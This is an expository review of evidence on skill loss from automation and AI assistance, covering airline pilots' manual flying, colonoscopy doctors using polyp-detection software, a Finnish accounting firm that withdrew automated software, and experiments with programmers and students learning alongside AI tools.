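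The studies suggest that without practice, pilots become less precise at flying by hand but usually remain competent. Their ability to navigate and diagnose faults without the computer seems weaker. This second conclusion relies heavily on data from 16 volunteers, though it agrees with the 1971 experiment, the only one of these studies to test the same people before and after a break.

The two kinds of skill also affect each other. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they fly by predicting what the aircraft will do, which takes little mental effort once they are good at it. A pilot who has to concentrate on holding the speed has less attention left for working out why an instrument looks wrong. A slight loss of hand-flying skill may therefore matter most in an emergency, and none of the tests of approach accuracy would show this.

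### Official advice and what airlines do

In *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, concluded that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills. In 2013 the American regulator, the FAA, issued a safety alert urging airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. According to Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025), another American alert in 2017 recommended letting pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical.

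The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) replaced these brief alerts with fuller guidance on manual flying, monitoring, managing automation and controlling an aircraft's energy. Its recommendations to airlines are not binding. One is that their policies on using automation should not be too prescriptive.

In Europe, EASA took a similar position in 2013, recommending hand-flying exercises in every pilot's regular training and, where conditions allowed, hand-flying on ordinary flights. Its updated bulletin of June 2025 advises pilots to assess the risks before hand-flying on those flights. But Leonidov notes that neither the American nor the European rules require pilots to practise hand-flying more often than at their yearly checks.

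Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of 22 or 23 airlines by International Development of Technology, whose president, Sunjoo Advani, presented the results. All the European airlines said they trained pilots in manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. Across all regions, 30% of respondents admitted they knew little about how well their own pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines said they knew, but Advani doubted that they did.

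Respondents also said pilots avoid practice because many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying with passengers aboard, and because pilots fear being flagged when airlines check flight data for deviations. Less experienced pilots practise less, although they have more to learn. The survey is small and relies on what training managers chose to report, so "crisis" is a strong word for what it found. But the fear of monitoring is a problem for any policy that merely permits practice, since a pilot who leaves the autopilot on takes no personal risk.

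Nobody has established how often pilots need to practise. Leonidov tries to calculate it with a standard formula for forgetting,

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

where R is the level of skill, *t* is the time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive skills fell by about 30% over four months. If that were right, a pilot would drop below Leonidov's minimum of 80% after about two and a half months. But Casner's team tested each pilot once and measured no decline over time. Their paper does contain a figure of roughly 30%, but it is the share of the variation in navigation errors that went with mind-wandering. The four months seem to come from the 1971 experiment. A training schedule built on this calculation would look more scientific than it is.

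### Whether more hand-flying would make flying safer

These studies show that pilots who have practised recently fly more accurately in a simulator. It is reasonable to expect that this helps in some emergencies, but none of the studies shows that more hand-flying reduces accidents. Leonidov counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which an airliner's crew lost control in flight. Reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the problem or wrong control inputs. These 41 cases may not all reflect a loss of manual skill, because late recognition is a cognitive failure and even a well-practised pilot can make a wrong input when startled. Leonidov accepts that the effect of skill loss on accident rates is hard to isolate.

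Practising on ordinary flights also has drawbacks. It increases the workload of both pilots, since one has to fly and the other has to watch more closely. Pilots told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22", because hand-flying risked a deviation and avoiding it let their skills decay. In one accident Ebbatson describes, the crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend and they ended up too high. They switched the flight director off and continued with raw data, but let the speed fall too low, and the aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators blamed inadequate manual flying skill, which suggests that pilots need practice, but the accident also shows the risk of practising on ordinary flights.

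A simulator removes that risk, though pilots there know that a failure may be coming and that nobody will get hurt. Casner and colleagues say that inexpensive computer-based simulators may be enough for cognitive skills. Those skills would be a sensible place to start, because they looked weakest in the tests and can be practiced without a real aircraft or passengers. Casner and colleagues are more doubtful about just telling pilots to monitor the automation more actively, since people find it hard to pay attention to a machine that seldom fails. Hand-flying with the flight director on is also a poor substitute for practice on raw data, because the pilot follows the bars instead of working out what the instruments mean.

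Strauch pointed out that American airline accidents became rarer while automation spread, so flying got safer even if pilots lost some skill. This suggests the problem is not urgent. But accidents can be rare even when pilots are bad at taking over from automation, as long as they seldom have to, and a low accident rate is no reason to accept accidents that better practice could prevent.

The rarity of these cases also makes it almost impossible to test by experiment whether extra practice prevents them. Leonidov's 41 cases come from reports covering about 450 million flight hours, or one case in every 11 million hours. If airlines gave half their pilots extra practice and this halved the rate, researchers would need roughly 500 million flight hours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Airlines will have to use simulator results to decide how much practice to provide,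 and they could improve this evidence cheaply by testing the same pilots every year without a briefing and keeping the scores.

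## Colonoscopy before and after AI assistance

Most of the simulator studies tested each pilot only once. Colonoscopy clinics, however, routinely record what a doctor finds in each examination, so researchers can compare the same doctors' unaided work before and after clinics introduced AI. A Polish team that made this comparison found a sharp fall in detection, a Norwegian team found no lasting change, and a Japanese team found improvement among some doctors.

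In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching the lining on a screen. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over the years, because removing them prevents some cancers. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single examination, and 9% of advanced ones, which are larger or look more dangerous under a microscope. Some of the missed adenomas never come into view, for example because they lie behind a fold, while others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them.

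Polyp-marking software helps only with recognition. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon. The doctor still has to steer the camera, clean the lining and look behind the folds.

Clinics judge doctors mainly by a simple ratio:

adenoma detection rate = examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma / all examinations

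Patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so a clinic's doctors could seem less skilful if its patients became younger.

In randomised trials, AI software usually helps doctors find more adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. The difference for advanced growths was much smaller (12.7% with AI and 11.5% without). *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* also describes the gains as mainly in very small polyps, and it is unclear how many cancers their removal prevents. For that reason, a 2025 American guideline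 made no recommendation for or against the software. Zhou's hospital tried it for three months, found no significant difference (40.1% with AI and 41.8% without) and did not keep it.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four clinics that had introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the AI turned on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average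 of almost 28 years.

| | Before AI | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | Not reported |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | Not reported |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma after the change were 0.69 times the odds before it (0.53 to 0.89), adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms.

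This was a before-and-after comparison. The trial assigned AI by date, but every doctor was exposed to it, so no group of doctors carried on without AI over the same months. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

The later group of patients had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and was slightly younger. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the odds ratio, so they do not explain the fall in adenoma detection. Other differences might, such as the reason for the examination, which the records did not give in 37% of cases.

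Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of examinations had also risen, from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that doctors may have been rushed or tired. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed places to people on their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations. The suspension matters more as another reason to think that the patients were different.

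The fall was also uneven, at 12 points in one clinic and 8 in another, but only about 4 and 1 in the other two. The two clinics with the largest drops had started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why detection fell most at those two clinics. It explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers did not choose the clinics for their high rates.

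The decline was also uneven across doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the unaided examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the drop in detections. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, and with so few doctors, the difference more likely reflects something particular to those five or their clinics.

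The adenoma counts are weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than critics suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports their objection that neither the number of advanced adenomas nor the total number of adenomas fell significantly. Adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, in line with the detection rate, but the fall narrowly missed statistical significance because that measure varies more from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas are so rare that the data would fit a fall or a rise of almost half. They are also larger on average, so a doctor who searched a little less well would probably miss small adenomas first. The figures still give patients some reassurance, since large growths are more dangerous.

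### Lost skill or less effort

Deskilling comes from lack of practice, but these doctors still did 47% of their diagnostic examinations without AI in the three months after it arrived. Most of the long-haul captains in the European flying study still landed to the licence standard after years of landing only a few times a month. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost a fifth of their detection rate so quickly with that much unaided practice.

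Reduced effort is more plausible over such a short period. A doctor used to seeing boxes on the screen may search less actively or withdraw the camera faster when the boxes are absent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without AI. They call this deskilling, but their description fits a change in behaviour more than a loss of ability. Osmani also asked whether the doctors had simply changed their habits.

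Some experimental evidence supports a change in habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they used polyp-marking software, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Because the participants in these studies had AI or expected it, the results don't show what doctors do when they know it is off.

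The Polish clinics' data did not include withdrawal times, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Reduced effort would be the natural explanation if the doctors had spent less time searching after AI arrived, while lost skill would be more likely if they had searched for just as long and found less.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI arrived. The rate for the whole period after AI arrived, with and without it, was 24.0%. If doctors had slackened only when the software was off, the rate on AI days should have been at least 28.4%. The fall on those days could be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02), but it suggests that whatever lowered detection did so on both kinds of day. Doctors may have searched less carefully all the time, with the software making up part of the loss, or fewer of the later patients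 may have had adenomas to find.

Budzyń and colleagues also question the trials that favour AI. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both ways will compare AI with an artificially low standard. At the Polish clinics, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures were below the rate before the clinics introduced it. This is a real danger for such trials, though Zhou replies that nobody can say how far it affects the published results without checking whether the comparison doctors in each trial had used AI.

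A doctor may miss an adenoma because they have lost skill or because they did not look hard enough. The result for the patient is the same, but the clinic needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Feedback on detection rates or a minimum withdrawal time might restore effort within days, whereas a doctor who can no longer recognise a flat, pale adenoma needs training.

### Norwegian doctors after the software was gone

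*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

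The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84), but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues had expected both groups to improve and to stay better after the software was removed, but they found no significant lasting gain or loss in either. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced doctors and 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced ones.

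The group's average detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% partly because three of the less experienced doctors did fewer of the examinations in the last phase. All three had below-average detection rates at the start, and they did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in that phase. The odds ratio is close to 1 because it allows for differences between doctors, which removes most of the apparent improvement.

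Neither odds ratio for the last phase is adjusted for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors saw older patients in the last phase and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes should have made polyps easier to find. These doctors had also gained about 17 months of experience on average since the first phase. Their expected improvement could hide a small harm from AI. The experienced doctors saw fewer patients returning for checks after earlier polyps or cancer. Polyps are common in these patients, so the change would make the doctors' results look slightly worse than they were.

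Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from growing experience and anything else that changed between November 2021 and June 2025. The phases were also long. Experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came, on average, about four months after their examinations with AI, so a fall in performance that lasted only a few weeks would hardly show.

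The results for individual doctors are inconclusive. Three of the experienced doctors found less in the last phase than in the first, and three found more. With around 100 examinations in each phase, a doctor whose true detection rate stayed at 30% could easily appear to gain or lose six percentage points by chance.

In another Polish study, Orzeszko and colleagues found evidence against never-skilling, the worry that doctors who train with AI from the beginning never learn to work well without it. They compared the first 1,000 unaided examinations of three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it. The AI-trained doctors had a higher detection rate, 35.5% against 30.3%. They also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, perhaps because they learned to search thoroughly from the software. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, and with only three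 in each group, one unusually good doctor could account for much of the difference.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors there worked both with and without AI from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

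They tracked the doctors' detection with a running total. In its simplest form, the total after examination *n* is

*S*ₙ = *S*ₙ₋₁ + (*x*ₙ − *p*)

where *x*ₙ is 1 if the doctor found an adenoma and 0 if not, and *p* is a target rate. The line climbs while a doctor beats the target and sinks while the doctor falls short, so a lasting change shows up as a change in slope.

Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced also improved in their unaided examinations. Those who had started below 25% neither improved nor declined. Regression to the mean would tend to lower the first group's detection rate, so its improvement is stronger evidence against harm than it would otherwise be.

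The study cannot show that AI caused the improvement, because doctors may get better over three years anyway and the hospital had no comparison group that never used the software. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, praises the results but notes that they come from a single centre, that the study included no beginners, and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

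A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out a more worrying pattern in the same data. In the rooms without AI, doctors found more adenomas of 6 mm or larger and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a high adenoma detection rate would no longer indicate a careful search.

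This is worth investigating, but an experienced doctor rarely overlooks a large cancer, so a twofold difference more likely means that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI. The combined trials, which assigned patients at random, point slightly the other way, since doctors found advanced growths more often with AI. But if the patients in the two kinds of room did differ, the reassuring results for unaided work are also less reliable.

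### Whether the three studies disagree

| Study | How doctors used AI | Length | Measure | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On some days and not on others | Three months before and three after | At least one adenoma | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | For one phase, then not at all | About three and a half years | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | No significant change |
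| Okumura and colleagues | In some rooms and not in others | Three years | At least one adenoma | Rose for doctors who started high, unchanged for the rest |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in Norway no longer had the software. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Reduced effort would explain a quick recovery, because a doctor who has no software to wait for goes back to searching. But a slight loss of skill that a few weeks of ordinary work repaired would produce the same result.

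The Japanese results do not fit this explanation well. Doctors there also switched between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. So switching does not always do harm. It might do harm only at first, which a three-year study could miss, or the effect might depend on how a clinic is run and whether anyone tracks detection rates.

The Polish and Norwegian results are also closer than their headline findings suggest. The interval for the odds ratio is 0.53 to 0.89 for the Polish doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for Norway's experienced doctors, so the two overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who starts with a detection rate of 28.4%, an odds ratio in that range means a fall of roughly two to five percentage points. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large between the two estimates about 7% of the time.

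That calculation wrongly treats the measures as interchangeable. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, which are mostly what the software helps doctors find. If the Polish doctors had begun missing very small adenomas but still found the larger ones, Norway's measure would have shown little or no change. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this possibility.

Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest and perhaps temporary fall in unaided detection. A large and lasting fall is hard to reconcile with Norway's results, and none of the three studies shows that doctors lost an ability they once had. Sánchez calls the Polish result an early signal, which is about right. The description attached to Lenharo's July 2026 news report, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, goes beyond the evidence on colonoscopy when it states that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities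 of physicians and software engineers".

### What would isolate a loss of skill

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of computer assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the way people change as they keep using it. They propose measuring a *skilling effect*:

skilling effect = average result of people who had AI until now and have just lost it − average result of people who never had it

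If higher results are better, a negative value suggests deskilling and a positive one suggests that people learned from the AI. The colonoscopy studies lack a comparison with people who never had the AI. In such a comparison, both groups would work through the same months, so a change in the patients or the workload should affect them equally.

To estimate the effect, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial with a "double wedge". A computer would randomly assign each doctor to one of four patterns: always using AI, never using it, starting at a randomly chosen time, or stopping at a randomly chosen time. At each date, the researchers would compare the doctors who had just stopped with those who had not yet started. The random starting times would also show whether the software's benefit grows or fades with use.

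However, the skilling effect as they define it includes any drop when the AI is removed, whatever the cause. A doctor who has forgotten how to recognise an adenoma and one who has stopped making the effort to look would both count as deskilled. The trial could still provide a clue about the cause, because doctors who stop using AI would continue without it until the end. Reduced effort would be the better explanation if their detection returned to normal within days, and lost skill if it took months.

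Gan and Gan propose introducing a tool to different teams in random order and testing everyone without it, before and after its introduction. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get training to replace the practice they have lost. If that training prevented the decline, lack of practice would be the likely cause. They also recommend tests on cases with known answers, which measure misses and, unlike the adenoma detection rate, false alarms.

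For colonoscopy, such a test could have doctors watch recorded clips, some with a polyp and some without, and mark what they see. People tend to try hard when they know they are being tested, so the results would measure ability better than a day's work in the clinic does. If doctors did as well as before on the clips but found fewer adenomas in patients, the cause would be their effort or how they handled the camera. If their scores on the clips also fell, they would probably have lost some ability to recognise polyps.

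A test like this would not have to be very long. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 cases that contain an error and 100 that don't would measure a person's sensitivity, d′, with a standard error of about 0.25. If a doctor's detection rate on the clips fell from 80% to 63%, about the same proportional drop as in Poland, and false alarms stayed at 5%, the doctor's d′ would fall by about 0.5. Testing one doctor twice could not reliably show a drop of that size, but averaging the results of 19 doctors could.

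To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 25.4% in clinic records, researchers would need about 3,400 examinations in each of two groups, and more to allow for differences between doctors. The Polish study had fewer than 800 in each period, which was enough to detect a six-point fall but probably too few to detect a three-point fall.

### Sessions without AI

Lenharo reports an American survey in which 77% of physicians said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, found broad support for measures against deskilling, although AI was still rare in most of their workplaces. The survey did not measure anyone's performance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends that training for sonographers,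 who carry out ultrasound scans, preserve their ability to scan and interpret without AI, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that field.

Gan and Gan make a more specific proposal, modelled on the rules for reactor operators. Staff would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular tests without it, and work under supervision for a while if they fell below the minimum. The test results would determine the minimum, so that an organisation could not satisfy the rule just by counting hours. Gan and Gan have not tried this.

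The closest thing to a tested safeguard comes from surgical training. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes an experiment in which learners used a surgical robot to stitch a wound in a kidney outside the body. One group had AI guidance that showed the path an expert's instruments would take, and that group did better than the control group in three later test sessions without guidance. So people can keep what they learn from AI, at least when the AI shows them how to do the task. Polyp-marking software teaches less, because it shows where a polyp is but not how to search for one. The experiment also did not test whether practising doctors need regular sessions without AI.

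The Polish clinics came close to testing regular sessions without AI by accident. Their doctors worked without AI on about half of the days, far more than any safeguard is likely to require, and unaided detection still fell. If deskilling was the cause, frequent sessions without AI did not prevent it. They may have reduced it, but there was no group that used AI every day for comparison. Doctors at the Japanese hospital also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. A proper test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI all the time and others to work without it one day a week, then compare their unaided results.

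If the trials' estimates are accurate, doctors who turn off the AI to practise will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients out of every 100. A clinic could justify these misses if practice protected many other patients when the software failed or was unavailable, but nobody yet knows how much protection it gives. Practising on recorded video would avoid this harm. It would train doctors to recognise adenomas but not to handle the camera, a skill they practise in every examination, with or without AI.

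## Accountants and programmers: skills forgotten and skills never learned

In the colonoscopy clinics, it was hard to tell whether doctors had lost an ability or were making less effort. The evidence is clearer from a Finnish accounting firm. Managers there withdrew software that had handled a difficult task for years, and some of the accountants found they could not do the task themselves.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, were the first to describe the firm, which they call AccComp. It has almost 1,000 employees and keeps other companies' books. Part of that work is tracking the value of clients' buildings, machines and vehicles as they age. This is unusually hard in Finland because a company can write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax.

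Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts and 25% of the remaining value each year for tax. After one year the machine is worth €90,000 in the accounts and €75,000 for tax, a gap of €15,000. After two years the gap is €23,750. Someone has to record this difference every year for every asset, and a mistake becomes harder to trace the longer it goes unnoticed.

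A specialised program did this for AccComp. The accountants entered an asset's price and the method for writing it off. The program calculated both sets of figures, filled in a copy of the tax office's form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. According to the 2018 paper, the firm used the program for over a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account, gives the period as seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

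### What the accountants could no longer do

In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced this program and the firm's main accounting system with a single new system, which had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the difference between the accounts and the tax figures, because the old program had done it automatically and the accountants did not know that it needed doing. One of them recalled hearing during the changeover that the firm had decided to leave out a "luxury feature", which was the function that recorded this difference.

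This was an omission error, since the new system gave no sign that a step was missing. The accountants had stopped doing three parts of the job:

| Part of the job | While the firm had the program | After the firm withdrew it |
|---|---|---|
| Working out and recording the figures | The program did it, and the accountants rarely opened its explanations | They did not know all the steps |
| Keeping up with tax rules | The supplier updated the program, and some accountants stopped listening in training sessions | They had to study the law and its interpretation |
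| Checking the reports | They sent reports to the tax office without close examination | They struggled to explain where figures came from |

Four people in the study had trouble with the task, but not all of them had lost a skill. Two had joined the department around the time the program arrived. One had never done the task without it, so never-skilling describes her case better than deskilling. The clearest examples of deskilling are an accountant with long experience of fixed assets and the team leader, who had understood the task well when he helped to introduce the program.

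### Why nobody noticed

The accountants had no reason to suspect a problem, because their reports were correct. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports before, but now rarely did. When it did, one accountant copied the program's suggested reply. She said that with such software "you don't really need to know that much yourself".

The managers had seen some risk and made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and passing the knowledge on. But they only encouraged the others to attend, and nobody tested what they knew. The one expert disliked the decision to withdraw the program and left soon afterwards.

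Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as two self-reinforcing loops, neither of which produces a visible mistake while the program works. In the first, the program makes the work easier, so the accountants trust it, pay less attention and gradually forget how the task works. Doing it by hand then looks harder, so they rely on the program even more. In the second, the firm gets more done with the same staff, so its managers see no reason to insist on training, and the accountants' skills fade faster.

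The researchers call the accountants complacent. The accounting manager also called them complacent, but still thought the software highly beneficial (Rinta-Kahila, 2024, *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*). The word is only partly fair. The accountants were legally responsible for reports they did not check, but neither account of the case mentions an error by the program, so closer checking might have found nothing. The managers' mistake seems worse to me, because they withdrew the program without finding out everything it did.

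### How the firm recovered

The accountants relearned the task by working out how the old program had reached its figures. They could still open past clients' records in it, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and traced each figure backwards. They also studied tax law, solved cases together and wrote manuals. AccComp made outside training compulsory this time, and it paid the old program's supplier to trace the missing entries and correct the reports. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The firm then added some automation to the new system but expected each team to understand the task for itself.

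The 2023 study covers one firm and relies on what people remembered. It draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived or while they used it. Some of the disruption would have happened even if the accountants had kept in practice, because the new system gave them far more manual work. The case shows that skill can fade unnoticed in an office, but not how often or how quickly.

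Buying the program may well have been a good decision. It gave AccComp years of accurate reports and saved a great deal of time, although the firm also went through a difficult period and had to pay consultants. The firm would have done better if it had kept a second expert and a written list of what the program did.

### Learning to program with an assistant

AccComp could rebuild its skills partly because some of its staff had once had them. A firm whose staff have always worked with AI may have nobody who remembers how to work without it. To see how AI affects learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers a tool that none of them had used. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme. Anthropic sells coding assistants, but the result is unfavourable to them, so bias in the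 company's favour is less of a worry.

The tool was Trio, a library (ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
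| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Finished both tasks | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |

The difference in time could easily be due to chance, but the difference in scores probably isn't. The scores differed by 0.74 standard deviations, though with so few people the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.3. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior, and those with long experience also scored lower with AI.

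The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, probably because people without AI had learned from running into more errors during the tasks and fixing them alone. It was smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, so the pattern is tentative and needs further study.

They also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

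| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
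| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything to the AI.

But the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who already understood this kind of programming may have been more likely to ask about concepts, and those who were lost may have kept asking for fixes. The groups were also very small. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the assistant to find out whether asking questions protects learning.

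The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in a single session. A programmer who scored badly could still learn Trio over the following month. The result shows how never-skilling could begin, but not that a career spent working with AI leads to it.

### Agents that write the code

GPT-4o was already an old model when Shen and Tamkin published, and many programmers now use *coding agents*, which change the files themselves. Programmers no longer have to do the typing and copying that a chat assistant leaves to them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of working by asking 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students had an agent that edited their code, while the others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave them at most five generic lines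 at a time.

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Some questions tested recall of the functions in the code, which anyone who had typed it would be more likely to remember. On questions that tested understanding, students with the agent were worse at explaining what a piece of code was for, but not clearly worse at predicting how the page would behave if that code changed.

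All the students then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from more complete code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is less reliable than the original one between randomly assigned groups, because a student who built a good page without the agent was probably already a stronger programmer.

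With the agent, weaker students produced code as accurate as that of stronger students but understood it less well. A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished page could not have told the two groups apart.

### Giving up, and help that holds back

The effect also appears outside programming. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but when they had to work without it, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had not used it.

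People take years to learn to read and reason, so they are unlikely to have lost those skills during an experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, which makes struggling with a problem feel less worthwhile. A similar drop in effort may explain the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics. But a beginner who gives up early misses practice and so might not learn the skill.

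How AI affects learning depends greatly on the kind of help it gives. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. One was an ordinary chatbot that would give answers, and the other was a tutor instructed to guide students with hints. On practice problems, students scored 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than students without AI. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same.

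The tutor therefore removed the harm, but its large advantage during practice sessions did not carry over to the exam. A school that judged either version by practice scores would have badly overestimated how much students were learning.

Knowing about the risk may not be enough to avoid it. Knowledge at Wharton describes a later study of students learning chess, which Hamsa Bastani also worked on. Students who could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted learned less, and the gap remained weeks after the training ended. In interviews, they said they had known that overusing the help was bad for them but used it anyway when a position was difficult.

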